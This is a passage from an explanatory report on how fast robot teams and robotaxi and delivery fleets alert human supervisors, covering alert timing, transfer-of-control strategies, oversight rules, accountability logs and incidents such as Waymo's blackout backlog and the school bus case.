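where u is the urgency, p is past performance and w is the person's share of all repair time so far. Past performance is 1 minus the person's average repair time divided by a time limit. Suppose the limit is 100 seconds and the urgency is 1. The person in the room takes 30 seconds on average, so p is 0.7, and has done 80% of the work. Their score is 1.7 / 2 − 0.8 = 0.05. The remote person takes 60 seconds and has done 20%, so their score is 1.4 / 2 − 0.2 = 0.5. The software therefore asks the remote person, even though they are slower.

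Compared with assigning failures at random, this method reduced the total time the robot spent waiting for repairs from 313 to 258 seconds. It also raised the share of failures fixed within their time limit from 69% to 85% and divided the work more evenly. People solved about 1.4 puzzles per minute with either method.

Random assignment is easy to beat, though, because it can give a remote person a problem they can't fix, such as an object too large for the robot to grip. A simple rule that sent such problems to the person in the room might have achieved much of the improvement. The software also learned from 20 minutes of each pair's repairs before the test, and a rescue team may not be able to provide that.

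Sharing robots can help even when the people choose for themselves. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, pairs who shared all 24 robots reported less workload than pairs who split them, and found about as many victims. The pairs who shared also talked more, averaging 178 seconds per session compared with 53. Two drone operators could share one list of alerts, but the list would have to show who is handling each alert so that they don't send conflicting commands.

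### What short tests with novices can show

Most of these experiments had each person try every version of the system, in varying order. Researchers can then compare each person's performance across versions, so 20 or 30 participants can be enough to detect a fairly large difference between displays. Simulations also let researchers give everyone similar failures. Such experiments are well suited to testing whether people notice a symbol, whether a forced switch slows them down or whether they lose track of the map.

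| Experiment | People | Robots | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 30 in each of two experiments | 6 or 8, simulated | 15 min |
| Crandall and colleagues | 12 | 8, simulated | 8 min |
| Gao and colleagues | 48, in pairs | 24, simulated | 25 min |
| Bahodi and colleagues | 21 | 3 or 6, simulated | 2.5 min |
| Jiang and colleagues | 20 | 1, real | 10 min |
| Genua and colleagues | 20, in pairs | 1, real | about 10 min |

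The sessions are too short to show whether people stop responding to alerts after weeks of needless ones. They also reveal little about rare emergencies. If 20 people each use a system for ten minutes, a fault that happens once an hour would occur only about three times in those 200 minutes. Researchers therefore have to make faults far more common than they would be in a real mission. People then expect trouble and are probably quicker to respond.

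Experiments with novices may overstate the benefit of some alerts, because an experienced operator would have noticed the problem anyway. They may also make other alerts look less useful than they are, because novices don't know how to solve the problem. Experienced operators might find a forced order of tasks even more frustrating if it conflicts with a routine that works for them.

A designer can therefore use these experiments to choose which displays to test, but should not expect the same times in another system. The 2 seconds people saved in Bahodi's game depended on a clear fault and a simple remedy. A drone operator who has to find out why a sector was reassigned may need much longer with either display.

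### The missing test

None of the experiments described here tested different quiet intervals with robots that reassign roles in less than a second. Lewis's robots followed fixed routes, and Jiang's participants had only one robot. Gao's 30-second signal limited how long people stayed with one robot, not how long the system held back alerts. Dahiya's experiment on interruptions used recorded video of robots that worked independently.

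Studies of vehicles that planned their work together come closer. Cummings and colleagues varied how often operators had to respond, but in steps of 10 to 30 minutes, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested reminders to pay attention rather than alerts about events. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examined how faster replanning by the automation affected operators' performance and workload. This is the nearest match, but how often software makes new plans is different from how long it holds back an alert.

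A direct test could vary both how quickly the robots make decisions and how long the system holds its reports. One simulated drone team could settle each reassignment in 5 milliseconds and another in 5 seconds, with both producing one reportable event per minute. The system could report events immediately or group them for up to one or three minutes, while still sending urgent alerts at once. If the calculation in the previous section is right, the best interval should be about the same for both teams. Each session would have to last about an hour, because a three-minute interval allows only three grouped alerts in ten minutes.

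## Can a person still oversee robots that act faster than people respond?

Drones 2 and 5 can swap search areas before the operator hears the alert tone. The alert comes too late for the operator to veto the swap, but they can still send both drones back.

Whether a supervisor's late order counts as oversight depends on the response margin and on whether the order can undo what the robots have done.

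### Three decisions with different margins

Swapping search areas is easy to reverse. If the operator notices a minute later that drone 5's heat camera is poorly suited to searching the wood, they can swap the drones again and lose only a few minutes of searching. The map and the next summary give the operator enough information to do this.

A robot that leaves a safety post is a harder case. For example, drone 8 might be hovering over a field where a rescue helicopter will land, sending the pilot pictures of anyone on the ground, when an auction sends it away to confirm a possible victim. The drone can come back, but an accident may happen first. Suppose the drone needs 25 seconds to return, and a slow operator's response and the command delay together take 17 seconds. If the helicopter lands in 90 seconds, the alert has to go out within 90 − 25 − 17 = 48 seconds. If it lands in 40 seconds,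 the result is −2, so no alert could come early enough.

Some physical actions are irreversible. If drone 3 drops a heavy pack of supplies from 30 metres, the pack hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later. No command can stop the fall, so the operator can intervene only before the release.

| Decision | Can the operator undo it? | Time left to prevent harm | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones swap areas | Yes, for some extra flying | Minutes | Map and summary |
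| Drone 8 leaves the landing site | The drone can return, but perhaps too late | 48 seconds or none, in the examples | A replacement must arrive first |
| Drone 3 drops a pack | No | None after the release | Approval before the release |

The software might take only a millisecond to decide to drop the pack, but it can still wait 30 seconds before acting. Designers can therefore give the supervisor time to respond by adding a pause between making a decision and acting on it.

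### Control before the robots act

Operators can also set limits in advance, which the software checks in every auction. One limit might stop a drone at a safety post from bidding for another task until its replacement has arrived. Another might keep all drones out of the helicopter's flight path.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) considers this kind of control compatible with a good deal of autonomy. People don't have to direct every drone, but they should control the mission's purpose and boundaries, the classifications that matter morally, and the rules for escalating problems. Within those bounds, the swarm can navigate, map and search by itself.

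Limits set in advance protect only against problems that someone foresaw. If drone 6 is relaying the rescue party's radio and nobody has marked that as a safety post, the team may send it elsewhere. Strict limits can also remove the benefits of self-organisation. For example, if each drone had to stay in its own area, neighbours couldn't take over a failed drone's sectors.

Requiring approval works better for rare actions, such as dropping a pack, than for frequent ones. At ten requests a minute, the operator would have six seconds for each. Longo warns that at such a pace people may approve decisions without really judging them.

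A robot waiting for approval needs a safe holding state. Most of the search drones could hover, but a drone in the helicopter's path has to move out of the way first, and drone 8 should stay where it is. Hovering uses power, so a drone with four minutes of charge beyond what it needs to fly home can wait at most four minutes before it needs a default action. For drone 3, this could be bringing the pack home, and the software should not treat a lack of response as permission to drop it.

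Some existing requirements describe such defaults. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues classified 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. One, from a NASA standard, requires a robot that has exceeded its safety threshold to protect itself, for example by stopping, or to ask the operator to take control. Another, from an ISO standard, lets a robot resume autonomous work after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. That rule makes sense for a robot arm next to a worker, but it would be a poor one for a whole search team, because one failed motor could ground eight drones.

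### When nobody answers

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes transfer-of-control strategies, which set in advance what happens if the person doesn't answer. Each strategy is a sequence of steps that determines who may decide and for how long. H means that the human decides, A that the software agent decides, and D that the agent changes its arrangements with its teammates, usually to allow more time. For example, H(5)A means that the agent asks the person, waits up to five minutes, then decides alone. HDA means that the agent asks the person, arranges more time if no answer comes, then decides alone.

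They developed this approach after problems with Electric Elves, an office system from the early 2000s in which software agents rescheduled meetings and volunteered people for presentations. At first, an agent that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, while other people sat in the meeting room. After the researchers added a five-minute limit, an agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without accounting for the annoyance to everyone else.

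To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate their expected value. While one person or agent is in control, it is

expected value = ∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of getting a decision after time t, Q(t) is the quality of that decision, and W(t) is the penalty for having waited until then. A strategy with several steps has one such term for each step, plus the penalty for any action that gains more time.

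Suppose Drone 4 has detected a warm shape beside a railway and needs a decision on whether it may descend over the track. The operator's decision is worth 10 points on average. The drone doesn't have the train timetable, so its own decision is worth 6. Each second of waiting subtracts 0.1 points for up to 120 seconds, after which waiting does no further harm.

The operator has an 80% chance of getting the question, and then takes 20 seconds to answer on average, with the same chance of answering in each second. In the other 20% of cases the question never reaches them, perhaps because the link to the control station has failed. The drone can also photograph the rest of the embankment while it waits. It loses 0.5 points at the start by doing this, but the penalty for waiting falls to 0.02 points per second.

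| Strategy | Operator gets the question | Operator stays silent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Ask and wait without limit | 8.00 | −12.00 | 4.00 |
| Ask, wait up to 30 s, then decide | 7.55 | 3.00 | 6.64 |
| Buy time, ask, wait up to 60 s, then decide | 8.92 | 4.30 | 8.00 |

If the operator never responds, a drone that waits without limit never gets a decision and loses 120 × 0.1 = 12 points. A drone that waits 30 seconds loses 3 points and then makes its own decision, which leaves it with 3 points. Buying time scores best overall because the drone can then wait longer without losing too many points.

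The calculation can also show when to stop waiting. If it were certain that the operator had received the question, each second would bring a 5% chance of an answer worth 4 points more than the drone's own decision. The expected gain of 0.2 points would always exceed the 0.1 points lost by waiting that second, so the drone should keep waiting. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if handing over the decision was right, and neither the chance of an answer nor the rate of loss changes, the agent should never take the decision back.

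However, a long silence makes it more likely that the operator never got the question. After 28 seconds, there is a 50% chance of that. The chance of an answer in the next second has then fallen to 2.5%, and the expected gain from waiting that second has fallen to 0.1 points, which equals the points lost by waiting. A drone should therefore decide at that point unless it is doing something to gain more time. If the control station confirms that the operator has opened the question, the drone can wait longer.

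In the version of the model that Scerri and colleagues examined most closely, giving the operator more time to respond helped most when the chance of a response was neither very high nor very low. The extra time is unnecessary if the operator will answer soon anyway, and wasted if they probably won't answer at all. Planning ahead also matters, since one long delay may do less harm than many short ones.

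A time limit is dangerous if the robot's decision could be disastrous. In the office model, H(5)A worked well when the agent's decisions were about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's decisions were ten times better. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users forbid or require particular actions. Drone 4's operator could forbid it to descend over the track without the operator's answer. If time ran out, the drone would mark the spot on the map and return to its sector.

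The office workers took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device, and the best strategy changed with their location. The five-minute limit is not a guide for robots, but a robot system might similarly wait longer for an operator who is steering another drone than for one who is looking at the map.

### Should the operator hear about every safety-relevant change?

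The NASA standard also requires a robotic system to notify its operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode. Mavridou and colleagues explain that people who are mistaken about a system's mode may do the wrong thing or fail to act. An operator who thinks drone 8 is still at the landing site might tell the helicopter it is safe to land.

Longo, citing Sterz and colleagues, says that effective oversight requires the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A notice provides only some of the knowledge, and Longo stresses that it is not enough. An operator who gets one too late to act may become a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the system who takes the blame for failures elsewhere in it. Longo also prefers brief explanations suited to the operator's role, because raw information can overwhelm people.

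Some evidence suggests that designers pay more attention to informing operators than to giving them the means to intervene. Mavridou and colleagues checked their categories on 448 further requirements from 19 other sources. Forty covered the visibility of a system's status and six covered notices of mode changes, but only four covered overriding or shutting down a robot, three restarting it, and one recovering from a failure. The researchers see this as a real gap in specifications. The counts do not measure importance, since one requirement for a reliable stop command could matter more than a dozen about displays.

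The NASA requirement covers safety-critical operations, not all role changes, so the disagreement is smaller than it first seems. The requirement would apply to drone 8's departure but not to an ordinary swap of search areas. The difficult cases are changes that nobody knows in advance will matter, such as the departure of drone 6, which happens to be relaying radio signals.

In interviews about the taxonomy, several of the five experts emphasised shared situation awareness, meaning that people and robots have the same accurate picture of the task and of each other. Experts also pointed out that information meant for general awareness can become urgent. For example, Drone 6's position might not matter until the rescue party walks behind a hill and depends on the drone for radio contact. The software should therefore reassess which roles are critical as the mission changes, and tell the operator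 when it reclassifies one.

When a robot team constantly reassigns roles, there is a stronger case for alerting the operator to selected changes than to all of them, because the operator can't act on most of them. A reasonable objection is that this gives the designer too much influence. Longo notes that alert thresholds affect what operators notice, and that an early design choice can become standard procedure. The complete list of changes should therefore remain available, so that operators can find what the software left out and challenge its choices.

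Mavridou and colleagues say that a notice should let the operator prepare for the change, which is impossible if the change is over in a tenth of a second. A robot in a safety-critical role should therefore announce a change and wait before making it. Drone 8 could report that it plans to leave in 30 seconds, name its replacement, and stay if the replacement doesn't arrive.

### What do the rules say about timing?

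Longo notes that the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used in emergency dispatch, in emergency patient triage and as safety components of critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

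Article 14 sets no minimum time for a person to respond. One could argue that oversight is not effective if every alert comes too late, but regulators or courts would have to decide how that applies to a particular system.

These duties do not apply yet. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

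The search team might count as high-risk if its software decided which casualties get help first, but probably not if it only divided up sectors. The Act leaves it to aviation law to set detailed requirements for AI that serves as a safety component of the drones. It excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to armed systems, so it does not help with an unarmed search team. Its predecessor, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), explicitly excluded unarmed, unmanned platforms.

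The Department of Defense requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 directive, like the earlier one, does not explain what "appropriate levels" means.

The directive mentions timing but doesn't give a number of seconds. A weapon has to complete an engagement within a timeframe that matches the commander's and operator's intentions, or else end the engagement or get further input. The directive also defines operator-supervised weapons as those that let a person stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. That limit is close to a response margin because it depends on the outcome.

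These provisions may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but there seems to be no public report of a new version.

In a human factors standard quoted by Mavridou and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration advises that early warnings of an automation failure should take into account how long the user needs to adjust to the resulting change in workload. The deadline calculation for alerts follows the same principle.

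### Who is responsible for an alert that the system held back?

Suppose drone 8 leaves the landing site at 10:04:00. The software classes this as a routine role change and holds the alert for up to three minutes. At 10:05:30, the helicopter lands and injures a walker whom the pilot would have seen in the drone's pictures. If the log contains only alerts and commands, the operator will appear to have done nothing for 90 seconds.

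It would be unfair to blame the operator for ignoring an alert they never got. They might share responsibility if their job included checking the landing site on the map and they had time to do it. Longo argues that responsibility should match what each person was able and authorised to do. He suggests that engineers answer for the interface, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for procedures and training.

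The organisation should record who decided which events can wait during a quiet interval, who set the maximum delay, and who approved the tests. Holding back an alert is not necessarily negligent, since unnecessary alerts also do harm. A decision to hold an alert should be judged on whether it was reasonable given the information available to people and the software at the time.

Longo also distinguishes failures of competence or overload from culpable violations and from reasonable disagreements about the rules. An engineer under pressure may have forgotten to mark the landing site as a safety post, in which case retraining might help. A commander may have extended the interval beyond the approved limit, and disciplinary action might be right. Or the whole team may have chosen three minutes after careful tests and then met a very unusual case, which calls for a better rule. These distinctions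 are ethical, and legal liability will depend on the country and the contracts involved.

To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of the alerts that the system held back as well as those it sent. Longo recommends logging the reasons available at the time, not just the outcome. For drone 8, the log might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The event | Drone 8 left the landing site at 10:04:00.120 |
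| What the software knew | Helicopter due at 10:05:30, no replacement drone |
| How it classed the event | Routine, no deadline |
| Why it held the alert | Quiet interval in force, operator steering drone 3 |
| The rule and who approved it | 180-second limit, version 12, mission commander |
| What the operator could see | Drone 8 moving on the map, no warning symbol |
| Alert and response | No alert before the landing, no command |

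This record would show that the software had the helicopter's expected arrival time but did not use it to calculate a deadline for the alert. Based on the earlier figures for the return flight and the operator's response, the software should have sent the alert by 10:04:48.

A fast team also needs accurate clocks. If two drones' clocks differ by half a second, investigators may not be able to tell which of several reassignments came first. The log should also record the software version and settings, since an update could change how the system classifies an event. Longo points to proposals for logs that reveal tampering, which would help if the organisation under investigation also controls the records.

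Some systems may delay an alert because sensors suggest the operator is busy. Longo warns that employers could later use data from these sensors to rank or discipline people, even if they collected it for safety. The log could keep the estimate that influenced the alert, such as "80% likely to be busy", but not the recordings of the operator's eyes or heartbeat. But investigators could not then check whether the estimate was right, so the organisation might keep the recordings briefly under someone else's control.

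The organisation can use these logs before an accident happens. Each week, someone could review a sample of held alerts and check whether the operator should have received any of them sooner. If several of those late alerts concerned safety posts, the designers could change how the software classifies such posts instead of shortening the quiet interval for everything.

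## How do working robot fleets call for human help?

Robotaxi companies run some of the largest fleets that call people for help. The cars in each fleet share a help desk but, unlike the search drones, do not take over one another's work. In February and March 2026, seven companies described these help desks in letters to US Senator Edward J. Markey, who had asked how often people step in, how quickly they respond and whether they ever drive the vehicles.

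### Answering a vehicle's question

A driverless Aurora truck sends a request for help when it meets something like an unusual road closure (Aurora, 2026). A specialist gives advice, and the truck follows it only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

When a Motional car meets confusing traffic controls in a pick-up area, it stops and sends the help desk a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6% because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Designers therefore have to keep reviewing which events deserve an alert, since these can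 change within a few years.

Waymo's cars sometimes request help as an extra check, even when they could confidently proceed. The requests range from checking whether the car is clean to finding a way around an obstacle. The car stays in control while it waits, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Most of these requests are therefore unnecessary in hindsight. They probably do less harm than needless alarms on a hospital ward, because answering them is the agents' main job, but they can still lengthen the queue for an agent.

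A collision also triggers an alert, which Waymo says is designed to reach an agent in about a tenth of a second. The car is designed to pull over with or without the agent's confirmation. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a student and stopped in its lane. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

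### Driving by remote control

Of the seven companies, only Tesla reports letting its staff drive a car remotely on public roads. As a last resort, they may take over when the car is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car a short distance, at 2 miles per hour, onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, agents had used it only in training.

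Remote driving is much more sensitive to transmission delay than answering a question. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. The office found no equivalent limit for remote advice.

The companies that gave Markey's office figures reported typical one-way delays of 80 to 300 milliseconds. His office sees this variation as a safety risk. But for a stopped car waiting for advice, even 300 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds an agent needs to understand the scene. The length of the queue for an agent is likely to matter more than the transmission delay.

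### How many cars per person?

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, though some of the cars would have been charging or parked. Software assigns each request to a free agent with the right training, who then returns to the pool. Agents don't watch particular cars.

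Waymo does not publish how much help its cars need, but its other figures set an upper limit. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute. In that minute, 70 agents can give at most 70 minutes of attention, or about 11 seconds per mile. The true average must be lower, since agents also wait for requests, but a difficult mile could still take several minutes of an agent's time.

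Waymo says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time to review the request. Some answers could still take much longer. If agents answered 99% of requests in 5 seconds and the other 1% in ten minutes, the average would be about 11 seconds. Anyone calculating the latest time for an alert would need to know how slow the slow answers are and how often they occur.

To keep queues short, Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. The search team could similarly keep a drone on the ground when its operator has too much to do, instead of only delaying alerts from drones already in the air.

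### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm this. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

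The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

Such a queue can grow quickly. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, they have time to spare, but at 200 the queue grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. The 30 seconds and the request rates are assumptions because Waymo has not published the real figures.

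A power cut gives every car in the area the same problem at once, which the basic fan-out formula does not allow for. A drone team could face something similar if the wind picked up or a radio relay failed.

Waymo responded by changing when its cars request confirmation. It had introduced the requests when its fleet was smaller, and it now gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights less hesitantly. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company also described a new system for prioritising operational problems. A drone team might similarly ask the operator one question about the wind and apply the answer to every affected drone.

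Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A's request first achieves nothing. Smith suggests that gridlock may be hard to clear when a company treats each car as independent, because someone has to work out which car to free first. A help desk for separate vehicles can therefore have the same problem as a robot team whose members depend on one another.

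Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, should count as highly automated. A drone may be able to hover safely for a few minutes, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine is not waiting safely.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Human helpers can also respond in time but give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the help desk the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading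 Student Passengers* (2026).

All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way. But if it asks a person what an object is because its software can't identify it with confidence, it has less basis for rejecting the answer.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent saw outdated information because of a slow connection. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the car had been stationary and the stop arms were still out when it began to move. The agent may also have made a mistake, but the NTSB has not determined the cause.

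The wrong "no" put children at risk, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept the car waiting a little longer. A safer rule might let one agent keep the car stopped but require two to send it past the bus. The second check would take more staff time, so it would suit rare and dangerous cases better than questions about a dirty seat.

The incident was part of a wider problem with Waymo cars and school buses, which may not have involved an agent in every case. Waymo had already announced a software recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026.

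### Delivery robots on the pavement

Woowa Brothers' delivery robots in Seoul covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention after two years of commercial service, according to Rojas (2026) in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. The figure comes from the company, as reported by The Korea Times, not from an independent study.

Measuring autonomy by share of distance can understate the need for help. On a one-kilometre trip, 0.8% is 8 metres, about the width of a street, so a robot could need help at a crossing on every delivery and still drive 99.2% of the distance autonomously. The measure also leaves out time spent waiting, such as five minutes for help with a stuck wheel.

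The staffing figures are more informative. Interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth, and one operator can now supervise more than 20 robots instead of two or three. Both changed by roughly the same factor, as expected if interventions take up most of the operator's time. But these figures don't show how long a robot waits when two need help at the same time.

Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, announced in December 2026 that new software had reduced interventions by a third in its early rollout. Rojas gives no starting rate, so the drop could be from 30 interventions a day to 20 or from three to two.

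Passers-by sometimes help before an operator does. According to Rojas, researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots saw seven pedestrians push a stuck robot. If a company counts only remote interventions, such cases would make its robots look more independent than they are and hide late or missing alerts.

### Search robots that share their work

In the Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA competition, each team's robots explored tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find objects such as backpacks and mannequins, and only one person per team could supervise them. Team CSIRO Data61, which tied for the top score in the 2021 final, used robots that bid for tasks and could continue exploration that another robot had left unfinished. Of the robots in this section, these are the most similar to the search drones, though they travelled mostly on the ground.

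*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams et al., 2022) tested how much an operator added to this team. Of its 16 missions, four were earlier cave runs analysed afterwards. The comparison used the other 12, which were half-hour missions on an outdoor course with 16 hidden objects. In six of them, the operator could redirect or drive the robots. In the other six, the robots explored alone, but the operator still had to check their detections because many were false.

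| | Operator could intervene | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scored report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The operators drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. Most of the time, the robots followed priorities the operator had set. In one pair of missions, the operator helped the robots through a narrow gap that gave them trouble in the run where they explored alone.

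But the operators took longer to deal with detections when they could also direct the robots. The two delays together averaged almost three and a half minutes, compared with less than two when the robots explored alone. If the object were an injured person, the extra delay might matter more than exploring an extra room. Directing the robots may have distracted the operators from the detections. However, each operator did the run with intervention first, so they knew the course better when the robots explored alone. Robinson and colleagues also note that the operators were not trying to minimise these delays.

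Both operators were experts with about 100 earlier runs each, but they still sometimes lacked basic information. One said he could not tell that a robot had a motor fault until he got around to checking it and saw that it hadn't moved. He asked for "more of an alert system". But watching the robots work alone made the operators more willing to leave them undisturbed. One recalled a cave run in which operators who didn't trust the robots took control, rolled them over and damaged them.

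The system that a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built for the competition does more to direct the supervisor's attention. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface for four to six robots, each with more than 30 sensor readings and status values. The display ranks each robot's problems by how critical they are and shows the top one. A robot's status flashes red if the robot has fallen over, has a low battery or needs help, and one click takes the supervisor to it on the map.

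If a task fails, the software retries it several times and allows more time before reporting the failure. This spares the supervisor from handling problems that retries or extra time can fix, but it uses up some of the response margin.

The JPL team also made each alert quicker to handle. Reviewing a possible find took about 90 seconds with the old interface, because the supervisor had to switch between programs and type in coordinates. The new interface showed the picture and map together and met the team's target of 15 seconds. The supervisor could review nearly six times as many possible finds in the same time, so the team could lower the detection threshold and risk more false alerts. A better display can therefore be an alternative to sending fewer messages that need a human check.

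Kaufmann and colleagues tested up to 11 robots at once but preferred six, mainly because radio bandwidth was limited. They did not measure the supervisor's workload, so their results do not show how many robots one person could have handled.

In field tests for OFFSET, another DARPA programme, one commander used plays to direct more than 100 vehicles. At that scale, an alert about a single vehicle would rarely be useful unless the problem threatened the play or someone's safety.

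| Fleet | People and robots | What prompts human help | Do the robots share work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 agents, 3,000 cars | A question from a car, or a collision | No, separate trips |
| Woowa Brothers | One operator for more than 20 robots | A robot gets stuck or can't proceed | Apparently not |
| CSIRO Data61 | One operator, three or four robots in the tests | A possible find, or trouble the operator notices | Yes, by bidding for tasks |
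| JPL | One supervisor, usually four to six robots | A possible find, a failed task or a robot in trouble | Yes, and the supervisor can redirect them |

### What the fleets do not publish

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff help the vehicles. Waymo calls its figures a trade secret and argues that the number of requests is not a useful measure of the software's performance, since the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to using the number to measure autonomy, but judging whether 70 agents are enough requires knowing how many requests come in, including during an emergency peak.

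Regulators have also found it hard to get details. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that at a California hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled in the blackout or to give a timeline. Waymo later shared data on the stoppages, but at the city's hearing in March it still would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many operators it had for its fleet.

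Even complete records would leave some questions open. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo points out that one cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received, at least without an expert reviewing each case. The SFMTA, which runs San Francisco's transport, says the city's records also cannot fully show how the cars affected emergency services.

Missed alerts are the hardest to count because a request log has no entry for a car that should have asked for help but didn't. To find these cases, a company would have to compare its request logs with collisions, complaints, police reports and a random sample of trips without requests. None of the companies discussed here has published such a comparison, or the full range of times its vehicles wait for an answer.
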